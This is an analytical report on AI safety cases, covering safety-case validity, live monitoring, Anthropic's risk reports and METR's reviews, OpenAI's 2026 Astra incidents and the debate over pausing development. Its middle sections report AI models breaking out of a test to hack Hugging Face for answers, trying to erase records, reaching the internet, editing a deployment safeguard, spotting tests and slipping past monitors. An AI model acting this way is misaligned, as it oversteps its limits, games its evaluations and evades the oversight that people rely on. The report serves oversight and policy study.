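OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them within weeks. OpenAI itself writes the safety case and the dissent and makes the decision, whereas ONR, an outside regulator, can delay a nuclear project. OpenAI does want its internal oversight committee to see the safety cases and auditors to have enough access to verify them. ONR expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a safety case. The same disclosure would be useful at OpenAI, where AI agents do some of the checking.

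In November, OpenAI described reviews before staff use and before release. Together with these reviews, the guidelines are fairly close to the nuclear sequence, but a run can start based on documentation that OpenAI does not yet consider a full safety case.

### When a safety case stops being valid

A safety case can become wrong without anyone changing the system. An attacker may find a new way to make an AI model misbehave, and a nuclear plant ages. ONR therefore wants operators to specify the limits of each case's validity, including any time limit. Operators must also review their cases periodically, normally at least every ten years. They may bring a review forward if parts are ageing faster than expected, news comes from another plant, standards change or they plan to run the plant differently.

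If a review finds a major shortfall, the operator has to act at once, even if the review isn't finished. An operator that cannot justify the whole of the next period can write a case for a shorter one and a plan for shutting down safely at the end. AI developers could also write cases for limited periods. A case for a three-month trial is easier to write than one for indefinite use, provided that the developer will actually withdraw the model if it has no new case when the trial ends.

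Ten years is far too long for AI, because it would allow 33 doublings at the 3.6-month rate that METR reported. If a case covers a model's successors as well, the developer can calculate an expiry date from the safety margin. Let *m* be the factor by which ability can grow before the argument fails, and let *d* be the doubling time in months. The case then lasts

d × log₂(m) months

A fourfold margin lasts 14 months if ability doubles every seven months, but only about seven months if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, if writing and reviewing a replacement safety case takes four months, the developer has to start about three months after the first case takes effect.

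For one fixed model the change is slower, because its weights stay the same. Better prompts, new tools and newly discovered jailbreaks can still undermine the argument at any time. A developer therefore needs both an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the case early. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has both, in the six-monthly checks and update triggers described above. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI formally reviews the framework itself at least once every 12 months.

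The response to a trigger matters as much as the trigger. OpenAI updates a report after a material change under the governance framework, whereas training would pause over a problem of similar seriousness under the September guidelines.

### Cases that update from live measurements

In a dynamic safety case, the developer connects individual claims to measurements it keeps taking while the system runs. If a measurement moves outside its agreed range, software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful. Someone then has to restore the claim, replace it or restrict the system.

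A safety case for internal deployment might claim that a monitor catches at least 95 percent of a certain kind of misbehaviour. To keep testing this claim, the developer could plant 200 examples each week among the records that the monitor reads, and reopen the claim if the monitor misses more than ten. If the monitor's true catch rate is 97 percent, the chance of a false alarm in any week is 4 percent, or about two false alarms a year. If an update to the model has lowered the rate to 90 percent, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 99 percent. With only a yearly review, the developer might not notice the same decline for months.

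The measurement covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the developer thought to plant, and a model might do something unlike any of them or work out which sessions are tests. Every measurement could also be within its range while the argument connecting them is wrong, for example if severe harm turned out not to need much stealth. ONR similarly lets nuclear operators review different topics on a rolling schedule, but they still have to assess the whole site every ten years.

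### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has been updating its safety argument through a series of reports, several of which METR has reviewed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. They concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report came out on 28 October 2025, five months after Claude Opus 4 was released, so it could not help Anthropic decide whether to release that model.

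The report examined nine ways a model could prepare a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or leaving hidden weaknesses in code. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across sessions.

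METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day and agreed that the risk was low. METR had seen the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and had interviewed key employees. METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR still considered such reasoning unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

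Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a misaligned model would gain anything by pretending to be weak. Anthropic thought it would gain little, because a model that seemed weak would get less access and so fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that the model might want to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while waiting for a better opportunity. If METR is right, a low test score is less reassuring about future models than about the present one.

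The review process improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, including some new ones. Anthropic could make these corrections because METR saw drafts, whereas the reviewers of Google's case began after publication.

The pilot report also covered future models within a stated scope. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.1 was within that scope, so Anthropic did not need a new argument for it. Outsiders could not fully check this judgment because some of the evidence on how the models differed was redacted, though METR supported the redactions.

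Anthropic then wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version dated 11 February, and a second review covers a version METR received on 3 March. METR found the evidence in the later version generally clear, but thought more analysis would improve some parts.

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July. It covers Anthropic's most capable model at the time, known only as Model 2, which was used only inside the company. A safety case due only at release would have left this model out. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the old rating.

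METR reviewed that report in parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the changes it prompted did not affect the conclusions.

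METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 16 weeks after 15 July, long enough for time horizons to double at the pace METR estimated. If METR is right, much of the warning time had passed before the public learned of the disagreement.

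Outsiders have also become more dependent on METR's word. In 2025 the redactions in the pilot report were relatively small. A year later, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

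### The objection that AI safety cases start too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In other industries, a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. Most AI safety cases, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step in the argument. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI researchers adopt none of these techniques, they can't cite the success of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them.

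They also criticise having a separate "pretraining safety case", because splitting up the argument can hide how decisions at different points affect one another. Staged nuclear safety cases largely avoid this problem because each one builds on the last and carries over its assumptions. The criticism would apply to three AI safety cases written by three teams without consulting one another.

Feakins and colleagues would begin with a list of hazards and update it throughout the model's life. The developer first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces what it cannot eliminate, and names someone to accept the remaining risk. To eliminate the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, the developer would have to remove every dangerous text from the training data. That is impractical with so much data, so the developer instead trains the model to refuse and adds further guardrails.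 Training a model on people's preferences can also make it flatter users, so the person responsible has to accept that side effect.

British regulators require operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that an operator adds safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This principle seems hard to apply to hazards such as human extinction, where the possible loss looks infinite, because no cost is grossly out of proportion to an infinite loss. Feakins and colleagues hope that it can help with such hazards, but someone would first have to set a limit on the acceptable probability.

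A broader reply is that standards written for fixed designs fit AI models poorly. Engineers can calculate a reactor vessel's strength before building it, but they can't calculate from a training plan whether a model will cheat. OpenAI gives a similar reason for treating full safety cases as an aspiration. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and they note that AI has no established industry standards from which to derive safety requirements.

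Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to fall back on unprincipled judgements, and under commercial pressure they would probably approve dangerous models.

The reply is right about the evidence but does little to excuse a late start. A developer chooses the architecture, the data and the training environment before the run, whether or not it can predict the result. Some of those choices are very expensive to reverse. The developer can at least write down why it made them and what would show they were wrong.

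Westover's objection is harder to answer. A nuclear operator may carry an unresolved issue into the next stage with a justification and a plan, but for an AI developer the unresolved issue before training is how the model will behave, and most of the safety case is about that. Until there is a model to test, the argument has to rest almost entirely on containment. Before the run starts, the developer can agree with outside reviewers on which results would mean that the containment was not good enough, which makes approval under pressure less likely.

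## When the capability arrives first: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

When OpenAI published its guidelines for training runs on 28 September 2026, its most capable models were on hold for the second time in three months. In July, several of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, a different model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two capability thresholds, but it had not yet decided what safeguards that level required. This is probably the best-documented case of a dangerous capability arriving before its safety assurance was complete, although most of the documents are OpenAI's own.

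### From July to October

In mid-July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had left off the safeguards it applies to customers so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) reports that they also got into four accounts on four other services, where it found no sign of wider damage. The company had never planned to release the prototype, and Astra was not involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* adds that some of the models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done.

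OpenAI said its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. But Reuters' sources said OpenAI had not known what had happened until Hugging Face contained the attack and wrote about it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The dispute matters for any safety case that relies on monitoring, because a developer can't stop a model that it doesn't know has escaped.

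OpenAI responded to the breakout by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. The pause began before OpenAI had the test results that caused alarm about Astra.

Those results came in early August, and on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It told the public the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate steps were to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, monitor everything Astra did as an agent, and plan tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer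 slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued. Many other jobs involving Astra were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers, starting with safety research.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and on 3 September it released the model, 27 days after the first public warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced hacking features at first.

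The next failure came on 20 September, 17 days after the release, when an internal research model reached the live internet during a training task that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI expected to have to pause again. It lifted this pause on 1 October.

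### How strong the evidence of Critical ability was

A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web programs. This result is less informative than it looks because a perfect score gives no upper limit on ability, and some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra also did much better than Sol on this test, and it found two previously unreported flaws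 in the process.

The expert assessments are closer to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended, and supervised it only to ensure safety and check the results. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

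Results from Irregular, an outside security lab, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued from Irregular's results that Astra was only High. OpenAI had already acted on a "cannot rule out" standard in August, and in September it chose the stricter rating even though the evidence left some room for doubt. If OpenAI misjudged Astra's ability, it probably erred on the side of caution.

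### What the refusal rate shows

Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, while Sol refused 59 percent. The gap is too large to be chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals (88.4 to 94.4 percent for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 percent for Sol) don't overlap.

The comparison somewhat favors Astra. Other AI models wrote the requests with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. But the test sensibly guards against overfitting by taking half the requests from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data.

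An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent. For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick will often resist a similar one, but a safety case clearly can't rely on the refusal rate alone.

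The refusal rate was measured on the model without the filters and account checks that surround it in public use. Four outside companies attacked the full system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. These tests are better evidence about customer misuse than the refusal rate, although a future attacker may be more patient than the four companies were. OpenAI was still running a new round of these tests on 1 September, when it judged the safeguards sufficient.

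### What the trap tests show

Refusals are weak evidence about whether a model will act without permission, so OpenAI built a test for that based on the July incident. It took the hardest tasks from the same hacking benchmark and planted the answer on a neighbouring system that the model was not permitted to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get the planted answer in about 56 percent of the tests. Astra never tried to get it, and solved 1.3 percent of the tasks legitimately and failed the rest.

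This is a large improvement on the behaviour that had caused the most trouble. OpenAI also says it did not build training exercises to match the test, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. But seeing no attempts in the test doesn't prove the rate is zero, and the answer was planted on only two kinds of system.

Astra did worse on a similar test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which gave it simulated hacking problems where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In OpenAI's trap test, the model also had to work out for itself that the neighbouring system was off limits, so the good result there did not carry over to a fairly similar test.

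Astra often suspected that the institute's test environment was simulated, so it may have attacked only because it believed nobody could get hurt. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version and measured low rates of misbehaviour. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples, or 51 percent when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

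OpenAI's most realistic test used 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI replayed the last step of each task with both Astra and Sol, and a monitor checked for misconduct. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, or about one per 1,600 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra edited a safeguard that prevented staff from deploying unreviewed code. However, the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and in other tests Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misconduct.

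OpenAI published all these unfavourable results itself. Six days after the release, it revised the system card to stress that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings. That conclusion is right, but it would have been more useful on the day of the decision.

### What the monitoring figures show

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing costs of the work it monitors, not to its whole computing budget. The estimate doesn't measure how much the monitoring catches, but it is useful for planning. A developer that expects a Critical model next year can reserve the computers for monitoring now, and it would be hard to argue that the cost is prohibitive.

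Under the 30-minute rule, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, counted from when they get the alert. OpenAI aims to send that alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity, so a model could have about an hour in all. That could be short enough to interrupt an attack like Astra's first working one on the browser, which took 29 hours, but it is far too long to stop a model from copying a password or posting a file.

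In September the response was slower than the rule allows. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach after 15 minutes and that the run continued for another two and a half hours. If so, staff stopped it about two hours late. The automatic shutdown should have stopped the run without them, but it failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports. The system OpenAI described in November, which can cut off a model within 35 seconds of an order, addresses the weakness this incident exposed.

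IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's diagnosis. The safety case for the run assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitors would notice if it found one. Only the second assumption held. Writing the assumptions down gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop other runs that depended on the first once it proved false. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run only three weeks earlier, after it thought it had thoroughly strengthened its isolation.

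Monitoring also has to cover the right activity. METR reported in October that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps in coverage.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, which is a more lasting problem. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misconduct, and that the model could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better than those given only its reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It also warned that if later models continued the trend, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misconduct.

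This order of priorities is reasonable, but it makes the safety case depend more on evidence from behavioural tests, which Apollo thought it could not rely on. The tests and the monitoring both weakened at the same time, because Astra recognised tests more often and revealed less to the monitors that would have to catch what the tests had missed.

### What was ready when the warning came

The table compares OpenAI's safeguards before 7 August with what it added between then and Astra's release.

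| Safeguard | Before 7 August | Added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters against customer misuse | In use for High models since February, with upgrades for GPT-5.6 | Stronger refusal training, tighter limits for risky accounts, checks across conversations |
| Isolation of training and tests | In use, but failed in July; stronger controls under way | Strictest controls for all work with Astra |
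| Monitoring of models in-house | Staff coding agents and the main training runs, with wider coverage under way after July | All tool use by Astra |
| Protection of the weights | Controls for High models | Encryption and tighter access |
| Alignment tests before staff use | No blocking test | Blocking tests, then a period of restricted use |
| Monitoring of customers' agents for unauthorised actions | No equivalent system | A version of the in-house system |

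OpenAI was best prepared for misuse by customers. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February and had improved its filters with each launch since. Safeguards against customer misuse are the last ones needed, at external release. OpenAI was least prepared to contain and monitor its own models, which it needed to do from the first training run in which a model could use tools.

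Some of the added safeguards extended existing ones, which helps explain how OpenAI could finish in under four weeks. Because of the July breakout, OpenAI had also already spent more than two weeks strengthening its isolation when it got the worrying results about Astra. Without the breakout, the work on Astra would presumably have started later and taken longer.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

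OpenAI's rule for Critical models requires the company to have safeguards during development, and to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the rule began to apply.

On the most literal reading, it began on 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical. By then the company had set and applied its new requirements and restarted the large run under them. OpenAI would have met the rule without needing to halt.

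This reading is too generous because it would let a developer avoid a halt by leaving the rating open until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI did not read the rule that way either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

If the rule applied from 7 August, OpenAI met part of it. It paused the work that failed its stricter controls and kept the largest run on hold for three more weeks. But development slowed rather than stopped, and some of Astra's training and testing continued while OpenAI was still putting the new controls in place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting the framework itself. A defender could reply that the controls announced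 on 7 August were a specified standard and that the remaining work met them. That is plausible for security but less so for alignment, where OpenAI was still gathering the evidence it wanted before restarting the large run.

Before 7 August, OpenAI broke no promise that an outsider could identify, but the rule did little good. Astra must have gained most of its ability in training runs before the company started to treat it as possibly Critical. Although OpenAI had promised in its framework to start work early, it had still not written the Critical standard six months after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

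OpenAI's defence is stronger than these shortcomings suggest. The company found the danger itself and announced it within a day. It delayed a valuable product, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and published unfavourable results from outside testers. Its policy changed what the company did even though the standard was unfinished, which is more than many critics of voluntary policies expected.

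The critics have a good case too. The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, OpenAI's leaders agreed, and a committee of its board oversaw the process. OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to accept the argument, and outsiders could read only a summary of the report behind it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration after the July attack but also called for "radical transparency". The attack alarmed members of Congress, and the failure on 20 September gave them little reason to be less concerned.

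### Why the rule did not cover July

Full compliance with the Critical rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical, and the prototype was a research model that staff were testing rather than deploying. The framework's closest requirement was for misalignment safeguards on High cyber models, and it applied only before large-scale internal deployment.

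OpenAI later replayed the incident and concluded that its normal production safeguards would have prevented it. This is some evidence that those safeguards work, but not that the test was safe, because the testers had turned them off. They had a good reason to do so, since a model that refuses to hack looks weaker than it is. A dangerous capability evaluation therefore often has to remove the protections that would stop the model from doing damage.

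The evaluation then depends entirely on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop. A developer should therefore have a safety case for the test before running it, and should base that case on the most the model might be able to do, not on its current rating. Otherwise, if the model is dangerous, the developer will find out through a test that wasn't safe to run on it. OpenAI did have specialists supervise Astra's later assessments, and it had tightened its isolation by then.

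### Anthropic's choice not to pause

In August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but it did not claim that its models were weak. In its risk report that month, which covered a more capable model that only its staff could use, the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low".

A fair argument for this is that Anthropic had disclosed nothing comparable to the Hugging Face attack, and a developer has less reason to stop when its containment has held than when it has just failed. Pausing also has drawbacks, including for safety research that uses the newest models. But the absence of an incident is weak evidence of safety if serious failures are rare, and Anthropic's own models had occasionally got around network restrictions during training. Anthropic's case, like OpenAI's for Astra, also relied more on the belief that its models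 had no severe hidden misalignment than on its safeguards.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April because of its hacking ability, whereas OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most dangerous features. Anthropic's approach relies less on filters, since a few dozen known organisations are easier to vet and monitor than millions of accounts, and it gives defenders time to repair their systems. But it denies the model to everyone else, including many defenders, and works only until another company releases a similar model.

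Neither kind of release reduces the risk while the model is still inside the company. OpenAI's worst incident of the summer involved a prototype that no customer would have used.

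## Whether one developer can finish assurance first under competition

OpenAI held back its most capable models for a few weeks in 2026 and then went on developing them. A company that promised to finish its safety case before building something far more capable might have to wait for years while its rivals carried on. Critics of making such a promise alone have a serious argument:

1. A convincing safety case for a very capable model may not be achievable in the time available.
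2. Less careful developers will overtake one that waits alone.
3. Waiting alone may therefore fail to lower the total risk, and could even raise it.

Someone can accept all this and still want every developer to slow down together. By late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for roughly that.

### A strict standard and little time

Suppose an AI system outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual work, and we would tolerate at most a 0.25 percent chance that its developer ever causes an existential catastrophe. The safety case then has to cover theft of the weights, scheming by the system, and people inside the company using the system to seize power.

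To rule out theft, the developer would probably need the highest security level on RAND's scale, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. That is one level above the security that Google already describes as a task for the whole field. Building it within four years would be very hard, and it would probably slow the developer's own researchers a great deal.

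The risk from scheming is harder to quantify, but rough arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose the behavioural tests, internal evidence and experiments all go well, and careful reviewers conclude that there is only a 3 percent chance that the system is scheming. If a scheming system would eventually cause a catastrophe, the risk is still twelve times the limit. Monitoring and isolation that would stop 90 percent of scheming systems would reduce the risk to 0.3 percent, still slightly above the limit. If they would stop only 75 percent, the risk would be 0.75 percent. These safeguards would also have to work against a system that is better at hacking than the people who built them.

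AI could help with the work. Suppose a company has systems that triple its research output for one year, then systems that multiply it by ten for the next. If it loses half the gain to delays and checking, it still gets five to six extra years of work. But most of that extra work comes from the second year's systems, and the company can't rely on their safety research unless it already has a good argument that they are not sabotaging it.

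A pessimist might put a company's chance of meeting the 0.25 percent standard within four years below 20 percent. All these figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the limit. With a 5 percent limit, the 3 percent chance of scheming would already be acceptable, though the company would still need the security. So the first premise is strong if the standard is strict and progress is fast, but much weaker otherwise.

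In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls large training runs experiments whose results become harder to interpret as models improve. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts they will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Safety arguments must therefore rest on observation, but reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes researchers can overcome these problems.

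### When waiting alone lowers the risk

In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop its unilateral promise to pause. Its chief executive has since argued more broadly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

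The sequel also explains why a careful company might do more good by staying in the race. When new recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This influence is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, though Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

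Whether waiting helps comes down to a comparison. Let *a* be the risk that the careful developer adds by continuing, *b* the risk from everyone else while it continues, and *b′* the risk from everyone else if it waits. When the risks are small, waiting lowers the total only if

b′ < a + b

Suppose the careful developer's risk, *a*, is 2 percent and the others' risk, *b*, is 5 percent, so the total is 7 percent. If the careful developer drops out to wait, the total falls if the others' risk rises only to 6 percent, but grows if it rises to 8 percent.

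The risk from other developers could rise because the careful developer would lose influence, revenue and access to the newest models for safety research. It would also have less to contribute to defence, and Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The risk could instead fall because rivals would feel less pressure to hurry and would have one fewer source of ideas to copy, but nobody has measured any of these effects.

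Every developer also has a financial interest in believing that its own *a* is small and that its absence would make things worse, so its own estimate of the comparison deserves some suspicion. If four companies each add 2 percent and each believes it is the careful one, none of them waits, and the total stays at about 8 percent.

### What the 2026 pauses cost

Whether the second premise holds depends on how long the developer waits. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported, the time horizons of rivals' models would have grown by about 17 percent over those 25 days, and would grow tenfold over a one-year pause.

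OpenAI described its pause as costly, but it stayed in the leading group. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. So a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its place. The pauses are poor evidence about longer ones, though, because some work continued during the August pause, and OpenAI spent part of the time on security it would have needed anyway.

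In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a similar length of time. Its closest rival soon faced restrictions too, because officials judged that GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, according to Fortune (2026). When a company pauses voluntarily, its rivals face no such restrictions.

### The case for waiting anyway

Hastings-Woodhouse largely accepts the first premise, warning that researchers may not work out how to align AI systems smarter than people within the next few years, when many experts expect such systems to arrive. Hastings-Woodhouse nevertheless expects the government project imagined in the paper to pause, and wants its leaders to keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly.

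The paper treats keeping autocratic states from dominating the world with AI as a key priority, but warns that racing may be the wrong way to do it, because an uncontrolled system would be extremely dangerous whichever country built it. In the comparison above, this means *a* could be very large. If the careful developer's own system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, it is hard to see how the developer's absence could raise the risk from everyone else by that much.

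But the imagined project has no domestic competitors, and it belongs to a government that can negotiate with other governments. A private company has neither advantage, so the paper supports a joint pause better than it supports one company pausing alone.

A public pause might also persuade others to follow, which would lower *b′*. The events of 2026 are consistent with this. OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August, and Pachocki and Amodei both called for slower progress in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. But the accord is voluntary, and the attack on Hugging Face may have done more to persuade people than the pause did.

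A warning is also less persuasive when the company issuing it carries on regardless. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after releasing Astra. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own.

The best objection to giving up solo promises is that competition is the normal condition of this industry, so a promise that lapses under competition will lapse just when it is needed. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise is weaker than a safety case, which requires the developer to stop unless it can show that the system is safe. A company that is unsure about safety would stop under a safety case but continue under Amodei's promise.

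An unconditional promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little more than a conditional one, and it may mislead the public. A company that intends to stop could publish in advance the conditions under which it would do so, and ask its staff to hold it to them. Even a company that does not intend to stop should assess the risk honestly, because clear evidence of danger could persuade a government to make all developers stop.

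### Asking for a way to slow down together

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that safety depends on: progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back AI development. A safety case draws on the first two. A developer may have an excellent safety case that correctly concludes the next model is too dangerous, and still feel unable to stop.

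Staff at the leading companies made much the same point in late July 2026 in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists Pachocki and three of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign.

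Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. With two companies, each one's best outcome is to race while the other waits, and its worst is to wait while the other races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

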